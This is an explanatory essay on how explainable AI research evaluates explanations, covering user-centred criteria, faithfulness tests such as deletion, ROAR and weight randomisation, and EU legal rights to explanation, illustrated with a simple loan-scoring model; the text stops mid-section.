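# How explainable AI evaluates explanations, and what this teaches about judging the explanations of generative models

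## What explainable AI is and how it tests explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. It is needed because most models learn from data, so nobody writes down the rules that turn a scan into a diagnosis or a bank customer's records into a credit score. A large neural network also contains millions of interacting numbers that people cannot read as reasons. Engineers call such a system a black box. In XAI, an explanation is anything someone shows a person to account for a model's output or behaviour. That person, called the user, may be a patient, doctor, loan applicant, developer or auditor.

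*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) dates an earlier burst of research on explainable AI to the expert systems of more than thirty years before, which were programs that followed hand-written rules. Interest revived when it became clear that people were slow to adopt AI systems they did not trust. The working hypothesis was that users would trust a system more if they understood it.

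Some systems need no explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of sorting mail by postal code, where nobody asks for reasons because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the system works. They trace the need for explanation to incompleteness, which means that people want something from the system that they could not write into its objective. An explanation gives people a chance to notice what the objective leaves out. For example, a clinical model may be designed to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment, and a lender may want fair decisions but be unable to list every form of unfairness in advance.

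Researchers from several disciplines worked on explainable AI, with different aims. Machine learning researchers built most of the methods, largely for their own use. According to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, they cared about debugging and about approximations that show a programmer which inputs matter, while scholars of law and ethics wanted the internal logic of a decision so they could judge whether it was lawful, contest it and settle who was liable. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, contributed the practice of testing a system on the job it is for. For example, they judge a program that gives homework hints by whether students do better on a later test.

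The legal interest in explanations has since become an entitlement. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, contained no binding right to explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the judgment, states that the customer is entitled to an explanation that makes it possible to understand and challenge the decision. The credit scorer need not publish its algorithm, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* reports, and a court or authority weighs any claim of business secrecy. But the scorer must describe the procedure and principles it actually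 applied. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* connects this requirement to a discrepancy in the case between the real profile and the result the company had communicated.

### How people explain things to each other

Philosophers and psychologists studied explanation long before computer scientists did. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and psychology and complained that most XAI researchers were relying on their own intuition of what a good explanation is. The survey's account covers everyday explanations, meaning answers to why one particular thing happened.

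People who ask such questions want to know why P happened rather than Q, where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is what they expected. They often leave the foil unstated. Miller's example is the question of why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. Explaining is much easier when the foil is known. If a program labels a picture of an arthropod as a spider, it can explain why it chose spider rather than beetle by mentioning only that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. An answer to the plain question "why a spider?" would also have to cover eyes, wings and stingers. In practice, however, a system usually has to guess which foil its user has in mind.

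Everyday explanations are also selective. People don't expect the complete causal history of an event, and they pick one or two causes from a very large number, with biases that psychologists have documented. Explanations are also social. They are part of a conversation, and a competent explainer fits them to what the other person seems to know already. Miller adds that people find statistics less satisfying than causes, even when the statistics are sound.

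Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, reject part of this account, holding that some why-questions come from plain curiosity and have no foil. Whether or not they are right, a list of the causes behind a model's output is what Miller calls causal attribution, and most lay users could not turn it into an explanation themselves. The account also carries a risk, because it describes what people accept as an explanation. Miller observes that someone who mainly wants to win a user's trust may do better with a convincing but less likely explanation than with the true cause.

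### Kinds of explanation

A very small model is enough to show the main kinds. Take a lender that scores each applicant by the rule

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 0 × age

and approves the loan if the score is above zero. An applicant with income 2, debt 2 and age 1 scores 4 − 6 + 0 = −2, and the lender refuses.

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. Here the attribution is +4 for income, −6 for debt and 0 for age, and the three numbers add up to the model's score.

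A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. With the same income, the lender would have approved the loan if the debt had been below 4/3, because 4 − 3 × debt is then above zero. Wachter and colleagues proposed explanations of this form for automated decisions, drawing on the philosopher David Lewis's idea of the closest possible world in which the outcome is different. This form fits Miller's account well because it answers the question "why refused rather than approved?". Other changes would also have secured the loan, such as an income above 3 with the debt unchanged, or an income of 2.5 with a debt of 1.6. Which change is closest depends on how one weighs a unit more of income against a unit less of debt. Wachter and colleagues do not fix a measure of distance. They suggest giving people several counterfactuals, taking into account what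 each person can change.

A written reason, such as "Your debt is too high for your income," is the easiest explanation to read but leaves out the most. If an applicant suspected age discrimination, only the attribution would show that age had not counted, since neither the written reason nor the counterfactual gives any information about age.

Researchers have devised many other forms of explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) sorts them into fourteen types, including heatmaps that colour the influential regions of an image, prototypes that show similar examples, and sets of if-then rules. The loan explanations above are all local, meaning that each concerns a single decision. A global explanation covers the whole model. For the lender, it could simply be the formula, which is short enough to read. No readable formula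 is known for most large models, as Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, so researchers depend on post-hoc methods, which explain a model that already exists.

### Why explanations are hard to grade

Checking a prediction is straightforward in principle. If a model predicts whether pictures show spiders, we can measure its accuracy by counting how often it is right. Explanations are harder to check because there is usually no known correct answer to compare them with. Everything in the previous paragraphs about the refused applicant is true, but none of it is the single correct explanation.

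Even the attribution depends on what the applicant is compared with. The figures +4, −6 and 0 compare the applicant with someone who has no income, no debt and an age of zero. An equally valid comparison is with an average customer who has income 3, debt 1 and age 1, and so a score of 3. The contributions are then −2 for income, −3 for debt and 0 for age, which together bring the score from 3 down to −2. The applicant's income now lowers the score instead of raising it. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on what the applicant wants to know. Real models involve more such choices. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that feature-based explanations have no agreed formal definition, and when they surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 24 mentions of feature attribution covered 16 different methods.

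The goal is also hard to define because interpretability depends on the reader as much as on the model. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, a system is interpretable only if people can understand the account they get of it. The lender's formula is transparent only to people comfortable with school algebra, and if it had five hundred terms, it would be transparent to nobody.

Nauta and colleagues gather the arguments against judging explanations by whether they make sense. An explanation that looks wrong may come from a faulty explanation method or from a faulty model, and a reader cannot tell which by inspecting it. Suppose the lender's rule secretly put a heavy weight on age. A loan officer would then find an accurate attribution absurd and see nothing wrong with an inaccurate one that left age out. The field therefore distinguishes plausibility (how convincing an explanation seems to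 people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what determined the output), and has developed separate tests for faithfulness.

Researchers still have not agreed on what else to measure. Nauta and colleagues propose twelve properties of a good explanation, such as completeness, compactness and stability under small changes to the input. In a review included in *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a research seminar, Timo Speith found nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications, many of them overlapping or the same thing under another name. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that there is still no standard way to define or evaluate explainability. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed people who use explainable AI methods, and 44% reported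 that they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation.

### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers in the field largely share a way of classifying the tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim divided them by who takes part and how realistic the task is, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that their scheme still influences current classifications.

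Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on its intended users while they do their real work. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of doctors making diagnoses. For the loan model, a researcher could give the explanations to loan officers reviewing actual applications and count how many mistaken refusals they catch, compared with officers who see only the score. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a comparison with explanations written by other people, which is a demanding baseline. This kind of test directly measures whether explanations help people do their work, but it is slow and expensive, and experts are scarce. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, cite a review in which studies of explanations for medical images had 8.3 participants on average and 21 at most, though they found two larger studies themselves.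 With eight doctors, a study could distinguish only a very large benefit from chance.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people doing a simplified version of the real task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations of a loan refusal, predict the lender's decision on a new applicant (forward simulation), or work out what a refused applicant would have to change (counterfactual simulation). Participants are plentiful and cheap to recruit, and the experimenter can control time pressure and difficulty. But the test is less realistic, because the participants are paid volunteers with nothing at stake rather than loan officers. The results carry over only if the simplified task preserves whatever matters in the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim list how to ensure this as an open problem in the field.

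Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a proxy, a property that is easier to measure than the one that matters. It might count the features in an explanation, on the theory that shorter explanations are clearer. Or it might delete the feature with the largest attribution and check whether the output changes as the attribution implies. In the loan example, setting the applicant's debt to zero raises the score from −2 to 4, a change of 6, which matches the attribution. Such tests take little effort and anyone can repeat them, but they assume that the property is worth having. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore thought them most appropriate for kinds of explanation that experiments with people had already shown to be understandable. They also accepted them for immature methods and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical.

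Some researchers prefer automated tests on principle. Nauta and colleagues report the argument that participants favour simple explanations close to their own expectations, so the method that reflects the model best can score poorly in a user study. Other researchers object that user studies rarely replicate, or that small changes in settings generate thousands of different explanations, too many for people to judge. The argument about participants' preferences is a good one when the question is faithfulness, because users cannot see inside the model and their approval is not evidence of what happened there. It is not a reason to avoid user studies when the claim is that an explanation helps people.

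The value of the simpler tests then depends on how well they predict the results of tests in real applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed to find out with a large table that has real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. Each cell would record how well people did at that task with that method, and patterns in the table would show which simple measures can be trusted. But filling each cell requires an experiment in a real application. Nine years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers often optimise measures such as faithfulness without checking whether they correlate with usefulness in any application.

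### How often researchers test with people

The lowest estimate comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team searched Scopus, a database of scholarly literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. They read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

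The true share is uncertain and probably higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so the 253 leave out papers that described their experiments only in the main text. The search terms also paired words like "user" or "human" with words like "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Some of the 18,254 papers also use explanations for scientific discovery and are not meant for lay users. Suh and colleagues admit that their criteria are imprecise, but reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%.

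Researchers who checked papers one by one found larger numbers. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study. That share hardly changed over the years, while automated testing became somewhat more common. Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the relevant domain, so about one paper in twenty had an application-grounded test. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing.

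Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found user studies in 11% and claims of a faithfulness test in 56%. When the team answered 25 of the questions by hand, their answers matched the model's 88% of the time. The drop from 22% to 11% may not be a trend, because the two reviews cover different conferences and classified papers in different ways. Neither review includes the main venues for human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. For machine learning research, a better guess than one in 140 is that between one in ten and one in five papers include a user study.

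Human studies can also be weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many, researchers recruited college students to test tools meant for pilots or doctors. In many, they essentially asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no.

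## Who an explanation is for and what it should let them do

Testing a pilot's tool on college students is a mistake only if pilots and students need different things from an explanation. They usually do, because they know different things and have different jobs to do. In the loan example, the attribution for the refused applicant was +4 for income, −6 for debt and 0 for age, for a total score of −2. These numbers are perfectly faithful to the lender's rule, but they help some people a great deal and others hardly at all.

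### One attribution, four users

Suppose the applicant really owes 1, but a faulty program has counted the debt twice. With the right figure, the score would be 4 − 3 = 1 and the lender would have approved the loan. The attribution is close to ideal for a developer looking for the bug. The developer knows that the rule multiplies debt by −3, so a contribution of −6 means that the model received a debt of 2. Comparing this with the applicant's file reveals the error.

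The applicant does not know the multiplier and learns only that debt counted heavily against them. If the recorded debt were correct and they wanted a different result next time, they would need the counterfactual, which gives them a target (a debt below 4/3). The counterfactual would also help them contest the decision, because someone who owes 1 can see they already meet the target. But if the lender had recorded their income wrongly, the same counterfactual would lead them to pay back debts they could easily afford. To contest a decision, people therefore need to see the data behind it.

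Suppose a hospital uses a rule of the same form to decide whether a patient can go home. The rule gives +4 for the patient's oxygen level and −6 for their temperature, and it advises against discharge. The attribution helps the doctor see which measurements to check again. But to decide whether to follow the advice, the doctor needs to know how often the rule is wrong about patients like this one. The attribution doesn't show that, because it would be the same whether the rule was right 95% of the time or 55%.

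The 0 for age applies to only one applicant, so an auditor cannot use it to rule out age discrimination. A rule that deducted points only above a certain age would produce the same 0 for anyone younger. Even a rule that ignores age can refuse older people more often if they tend to have lower incomes. The auditor needs a global explanation of the model and the refusal rates for each age group.

### Knowledge and goals

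Researchers have often sorted users by role, such as developer, regulator or affected person. Suresh and colleagues argued in 2021 that roles are too coarse, because people in any role may want to check a model for bias. If a bank refuses a loan to one of its own developers, the developer wants to contest the decision like any other applicant, but is far better equipped to do so. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe users by what they know and what they want.

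*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) summarises three levels of goals that people have for explanations. The top level is long-term goals, such as understanding a model or building trust in it. The middle level is immediate objectives, which include debugging, complying with regulations, learning about a subject and contesting a decision. The bottom level is the specific tasks people perform with an explanation.

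*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes formal knowledge (from education), instrumental knowledge (from practice) and personal knowledge (from lived experience). Each can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the setting in which people use the system. A medical student has formal knowledge of diabetes, a diabetologist also has instrumental knowledge, and a patient has personal knowledge, but none of them necessarily knows any machine learning.

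In the loan case, it matters both who the explanation is for and what it should let them do. The applicant contesting the refusal and the developer debugging the model are looking for the same error, but only the developer knows enough to find it from the number −6.

### Which qualities matter for which use

Liao and colleagues studied how the requirements for a good explanation change with its purpose. They collected twelve criteria from earlier papers, and six usage contexts: improving a model, assessing its capabilities, making decisions with its help, adjusting its behavior, learning about a subject from it, and auditing it. They then ran two surveys.

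In the first survey, 35 XAI experts rated the importance of each criterion in each context on a five-point scale. Each expert considered one of five applications: investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis, or predicting whether offenders will reoffend. In the second, 32 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) with investing experience did the same for an investment adviser only. They first trained by comparing pairs of explanations from a film recommender and picking the one that better met each criterion. The second survey left out model improvement because most crowd workers have never built a model.

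| Criterion | What it requires of an explanation | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | It is true to how the AI reached its output | 4.30 | 4.38 |
| Translucence | Its own limitations are clear | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Uncertainty | It reflects how confident the AI is | 4.15 | 4.26 |
| Stability | It stays consistent across similar cases | 4.01 | 4.15 |
| Interactivity | The user can ask follow-up questions | 3.92 | 3.91 |
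| Comprehensibility | It is easy to understand | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| Completeness | It covers everything the AI uses, or applies to many outputs | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Actionability | It helps the user decide what to do next | 3.55 | 3.89 |
| Compactness | It contains only necessary information | 3.45 | 2.98 |
| Coherence | It fits what the user already knows | 3.23 | 3.71 |
| Personalization | It suits the user's needs and preferences | 3.14 | 3.88 |
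| Novelty | It contains something new to the user | 2.82 | 3.04 |

These overall averages hide some large differences between contexts. With both groups pooled, completeness averaged 4.28 for auditing and 3.34 for decision support, while comprehensibility averaged 3.60 and 4.07. For improving a model, the experts ranked faithfulness first, stability second and interactivity ninth. One of them reasoned that a person doing this work has the skills to investigate without asking the system questions.

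When the goal was to assess what a model can do, participants rated comprehensibility, uncertainty and translucence highest, at 4.24 out of 5 each, and faithfulness at 4.10. Liao and colleagues conclude that people will give up some faithfulness for an explanation they can grasp quickly. The ratings support only a weak version of this, because 4.10 is still high and participants rated each criterion separately, without having to choose between them.

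The two groups disagreed most about personalization. For assessing a model's abilities, crowd workers rated it joint highest with comprehensibility (4.28), while experts ranked it ninth (3.63). Experts ranked interactivity first for decision support, but crowd workers ranked it seventh. Liao and colleagues suggest that users may prefer to be given a suitable explanation without having to question the system, and that the field's current enthusiasm for interactivity may have influenced the experts. The groups did not differ significantly in how their ratings changed between contexts, although such a difference could easily go undetected with samples of 35 and 32.

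The surveys collected opinions about imagined situations. They are good evidence that people expect different things from explanations for different purposes. They do not establish that an explanation with the top-rated qualities would help anyone debug a model or make a better investment, and Liao and colleagues themselves call for experiments.

### What studies with medical users measure

Healthcare is a useful example of what researchers measure when the users are experts doing serious work. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working medical AI systems. In 75 of them, participants had formal medical knowledge, and only three examined how people with a particular health condition dealt with explanations. When sorted by Liao and colleagues' contexts, 50 studies concerned decision support, 24 concerned assessing a system's abilities,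 and one concerned auditing.

Researchers measured understanding in 33 studies and trust in about 30. In 23 studies, they checked users' answers against the correct ones. Of these, 17 were about helping people make decisions. About two thirds of the studies on that topic did not check whether people decided correctly.

Questionnaires were the most common instrument. Of the 33 studies of understanding, 17 relied only on self-reports, and just two used questionnaires to test how participants thought the model worked. All 11 studies of satisfaction used questions with fixed answers. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues do not count how often a measurement consisted of a single question, but they give an example of how minimal one can be. In a study of a clinical tool called CORONET, participants responded to the statement "I understand when and why CORONET may provide the wrong recommendation in some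 cases." A doctor who agrees may be right or overconfident, and we cannot tell which from the answer alone. A better test would show the doctor new cases and ask which recommendations are wrong.

The review found only two studies of reliance because it defined reliance narrowly, as willingness to hand control to the machine. About ten more studies recorded how often users agreed with the system or changed their minds after seeing an explanation. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues file these under "explanation power", but under the definition used here they are studies of reliance. Agreement alone is ambiguous, since a doctor who follows more advice may be following more bad advice.

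These studies rarely consider the qualities that Liao and colleagues' participants valued most. Only four of the 82 considered the model's certainty, and at most three considered whether the explanation was faithful to the model's reasoning. Neglecting faithfulness is partly excusable, since user studies are the wrong way to test it. Neglecting uncertainty is harder to excuse in a field where most systems exist to give advice.

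### What the law requires

The law partly determines what an explanation should do for a refused applicant. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the case of the refused phone contract, the CJEU said that to challenge a decision, a customer must be able to tell which of their personal data the credit scorer used, and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this requirement, because it is neither concise nor intelligible enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

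The loan formula would probably fail this standard, even though it is completely faithful and gives a developer almost everything they could want. A letter would be more likely to pass if it stated that the lender recorded an income of 2 and a debt of 2, that the debt counted against the applicant, that age made no difference, and that a debt below 4/3 would have led to approval. An applicant who owes 1 could then immediately see that the recorded debt was wrong.

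The real customer was in a similar position. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the judgment, her credit score was good, so advice on improving it would have helped her little. She needed to find out why she had been refused despite it.

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, contains a second right. Article 86, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide them. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

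The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cobalt, lists recruitment and creditworthiness assessment among them. It places AI in medical devices under a different annex, so Article 86 does not cover a diagnosis from such a device. The article does cover decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI output. Someone turned down by a loan officer could ask what part the AI's credit score played. But the article does not mention what would have changed the result, so it serves people who want to contest a decision better than people who want to know what to do next.

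As of December 2026, it is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended clause on dates. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that obligations the July 2026 amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. That suggests the right is already in force, but the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 does not yet apply. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that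 keeps its old model might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply to it.

### Can results still be compared?

If every purpose has its own criteria, a method that helps doctors and a method that helps auditors have no common score, and it is hard to see how researchers could show that one is better. This problem appears in the healthcare studies, where most research teams wrote their own questionnaires and almost none reused a question from an earlier study. Even the meaning of "satisfaction" varies, since some frameworks use it for users' feeling that they understand the system and others group it with usefulness.

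Liao and colleagues reply that a limited set of typical uses is enough. Their expert survey offers some support, because ratings changed with the purpose of the explanation but not significantly with the application. What holds for decision support in lending may therefore also hold in medicine. But the survey had only about seven experts per application, so it could have missed quite large differences.

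They also propose using the ratings as weights. Suppose a full account of a model scores 5 for completeness and 2 for comprehensibility, and a short note scores 2 and 5. With the pooled weights for auditing, the full account totals 4.28 × 5 + 3.60 × 2 = 28.6 and the note 26.6. With the weights for decision support, the note's total is higher, at 27.0 against 24.8. The same measurements can therefore serve both purposes if the weights are changed. However, a weighted sum has the serious flaw that a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another. The auditing weight for faithfulness is 4.66, so 1.3 extra points of comprehensibility make up for losing a whole point of faithfulness, which few auditors would accept. It would be safer to require a minimum level of faithfulness first and compare only the explanations that reach it.

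The six contexts also omit contesting a decision, which is the purpose the CJEU had in mind, and they don't account for what users know. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues report one study in which explanations helped experienced participants most and made the least experienced do worse, and another that found no significant difference between the groups. A result for specialists may not hold for trainees doing the same task.

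But the objection misidentifies why results are hard to compare. Most of the healthcare studies share a field and a purpose, but the researchers asked different questions, so their results are still hard to compare. Two studies of decision support that both count correct decisions with and without explanations are much easier to compare, even if one is about loans and the other about X-rays. Liao and Ziang Xiao later argued similarly for evaluating language models by their uses.

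## Faithfulness: does the explanation match the model?

An auditor who requires a minimum level of faithfulness needs a way to measure it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that it is dangerous to confuse faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model, with plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst thing the judge could get, because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

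### When faithfulness and plausibility come apart

An edge detector traces the outlines in a photograph. It has no access to the model that classifies the photograph, so its drawings cannot explain what the model did. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared such drawings with saliency maps, which are feature attributions that highlight the most influential pixels of an image. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the drawings. A map that outlines a bird can seem to give a good reason for the answer "bird" even if the model used something else.

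A faithful explanation can look wrong. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* reports that models trained on photographs of faces consistently classified people wearing neckties as not smiling. A map that highlights the tie is then faithful, but someone unaware of the bias would probably conclude that the map was broken.

Expectations also seemed to matter in a survey in the same paper. The 148 participants chose the best explanations of animal pictures and named the features they considered important. They tended to prefer explanations that matched the features they expected, such as the stripes on tigers and zebras. Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether.

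Comparing an explanation with answers that people have marked in advance does not measure how faithful it is to the model. The pointing game, for example, checks whether the brightest point of a saliency map falls inside a box that someone drew around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that if a model recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, this test penalises a map for correctly highlighting the road. To measure faithfulness, researchers have to experiment on the model instead.

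### Deleting and inserting features

The loan explanation passes the simplest such experiment, deleting one feature at a time. Setting the applicant's debt to zero changes the score by 6, setting income to zero changes it by 4, and setting age to zero leaves it unchanged, as the three attributions imply.

An image has far too many pixels to test this way one by one. Petsiuk and colleagues remove them in groups, in the order given by the explanation:

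1. Record the probability h₀ that the model gives its original answer on the full input.
2. Remove the most important features and record the new probability h₁.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing is left, recording h₂, h₃ and so on up to hₙ.
4. Compute the area under the curve:

deletion score = (1/n) × [(h₀ + h₁)/2 + (h₁ + h₂)/2 + … + (hₙ₋₁ + hₙ)/2]

A low deletion score is good because it means the probability fell sharply early on. Suppose the lender's model turns a score of −2 into an 88% probability of refusal, a score of 0 into 50%, and a score of 4 into 2%. A faithful explanation of the refusal ranks debt first, age second and income last, since income counted in the applicant's favour. As the features are removed in that order, the probability goes from 88% to 2%, 2% and 50%, which gives a deletion score of 0.24. A false explanation that put age first would give 88%, 88%,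 2% and 50%, and a deletion score of 0.53.

Insertion starts instead with an empty or blurred input and adds the most important features first. A large area under the output curve suggests that the ranking is faithful. With the loan model, the faithful ranking scores 0.90 and the ranking that starts with age scores 0.73. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes another variant, which deletes the least relevant features first and should leave the output almost unchanged. The score is the gap between the resulting curve and the ordinary deletion curve.

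The main objection is that a half-deleted input may be unlike anything the model was trained on. A photograph full of grey holes can cause a model to misclassify it even if the holes cover nothing important. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch of image on a plain background, which a model may classify as a balloon. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in a large set of photographs, and the model's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained a new model on pictures with the same damage, it reached 63.5%. Most of the information had survived, so the first model failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

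One reply is to remove features more gently. Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred picture because blurring creates fewer sharp edges. However, they delete pixels by setting them to a constant, since a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. When researchers control the training data, a better solution is to include inputs with missing parts, so that the model has been trained on such inputs before it is tested.

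The tester still has to choose what replaces a deleted feature. If the tester changes the applicant's debt to 1, the average customer's debt, instead of zero, the score rises by only 3. The attribution of −6 now fails the test, and the attribution of −3, from comparing the applicant with the average customer, passes. Both attributions are correct, so the test here mostly checks whether the explanation and the tester use the same comparison.

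### Removing features and retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues dealt with strange inputs by training a new model for every test. Their procedure, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), replaces the pixels that an explanation marks as most important with the average colour in every training and test image. They then trained a model from scratch on the modified images, repeating this five times to average out chance, and measured its accuracy. Better explanations should make accuracy fall further. As controls, they also tested a random choice of pixels and an edge detector, neither of which uses any information about the model.

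In the 2018 results, three common methods, including the plain gradient (how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly), did worse than the random choice. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the attributions from many noisy copies of an image, clearly beat it.

But the retrained model is not the model that the explanations describe. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information, and repeating the test with more and more pixels removed should reveal which. They also tried the procedure on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features mattered. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even with the worst possible ranking, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy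 stayed level until the informative features began to be removed, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

The reply is good enough for ranking methods, but the test can still misjudge an individual explanation. Suppose older customers repay more reliably, although the lender's rule ignores age. A model retrained without the debt figures could start using age and lose little accuracy. The test would then count against an explanation that had correctly named debt.

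A more damaging objection is that the ROAR result depends on the shape of the removed region. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the map. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple smoothing filter did so in 74. They also removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs without looking at any model. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. One explanation is that a model can fill in scattered missing pixels but not a large block.

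This weakens the 2018 ranking. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels, so part of the winners' lead may come from the shape of their maps. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also notes that the positions of the removed pixels can give the new model extra cues. ROAR is still a useful warning about unfamiliar inputs, but a better ROAR score alone is weak evidence that an explanation reflects the model.

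### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran a more basic test of whether an explanation depends on the model at all. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by. In the loan model, these are 2, −3 and 0. If we replace them with random numbers, say −1, 4 and 2, the applicant's attribution changes from +4, −6 and 0 to −2, +8 and +2, as it should. An explanation that only listed the size of each input would be 2, 2 and 1 both times, so we could reject it.

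The team randomised the weights of image models one layer at a time, from the output to the input, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a model to memorise the new labels. A method that explains how pictures relate to labels should give very different maps for this model and one trained on the correct labels.

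The plain gradient passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backprop, which modifies the gradient and tends to give cleaner-looking pictures, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Two other methods produced maps that still showed the bird after much of the network had been randomised, although the signs of the attributions were scrambled. Someone judging these maps by eye could have missed the problem.

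The main objection is that the test pictures were too simple. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observe that a photograph with one centred object contains little else for a map to highlight. A random network and a trained one may both respond to that object, so similar maps don't necessarily mean that the method is at fault. They built tasks in which only part of the picture mattered. In one, each image combined a handwritten digit with a drawn shape, and one model learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object for each model, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also depend on how the weights are randomised.

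Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle that a map unrelated to the model cannot explain it, but they dispute how much we can learn from the test. If a method fails on one set of pictures, we should try it on others before rejecting it. If it passes, its maps respond to the model in some way, but they may still be wrong about which features mattered.

### Comparing explanations with a known answer

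Researchers who create artificial data can decide which features matter. For example, they can generate birds whose species depends only on the beak and wings, train a model to tell the species apart, and measure how much each explanation overlaps with those parts. This is a localisation test like the pointing game, but the design of the data determines the right location instead of someone's opinion.

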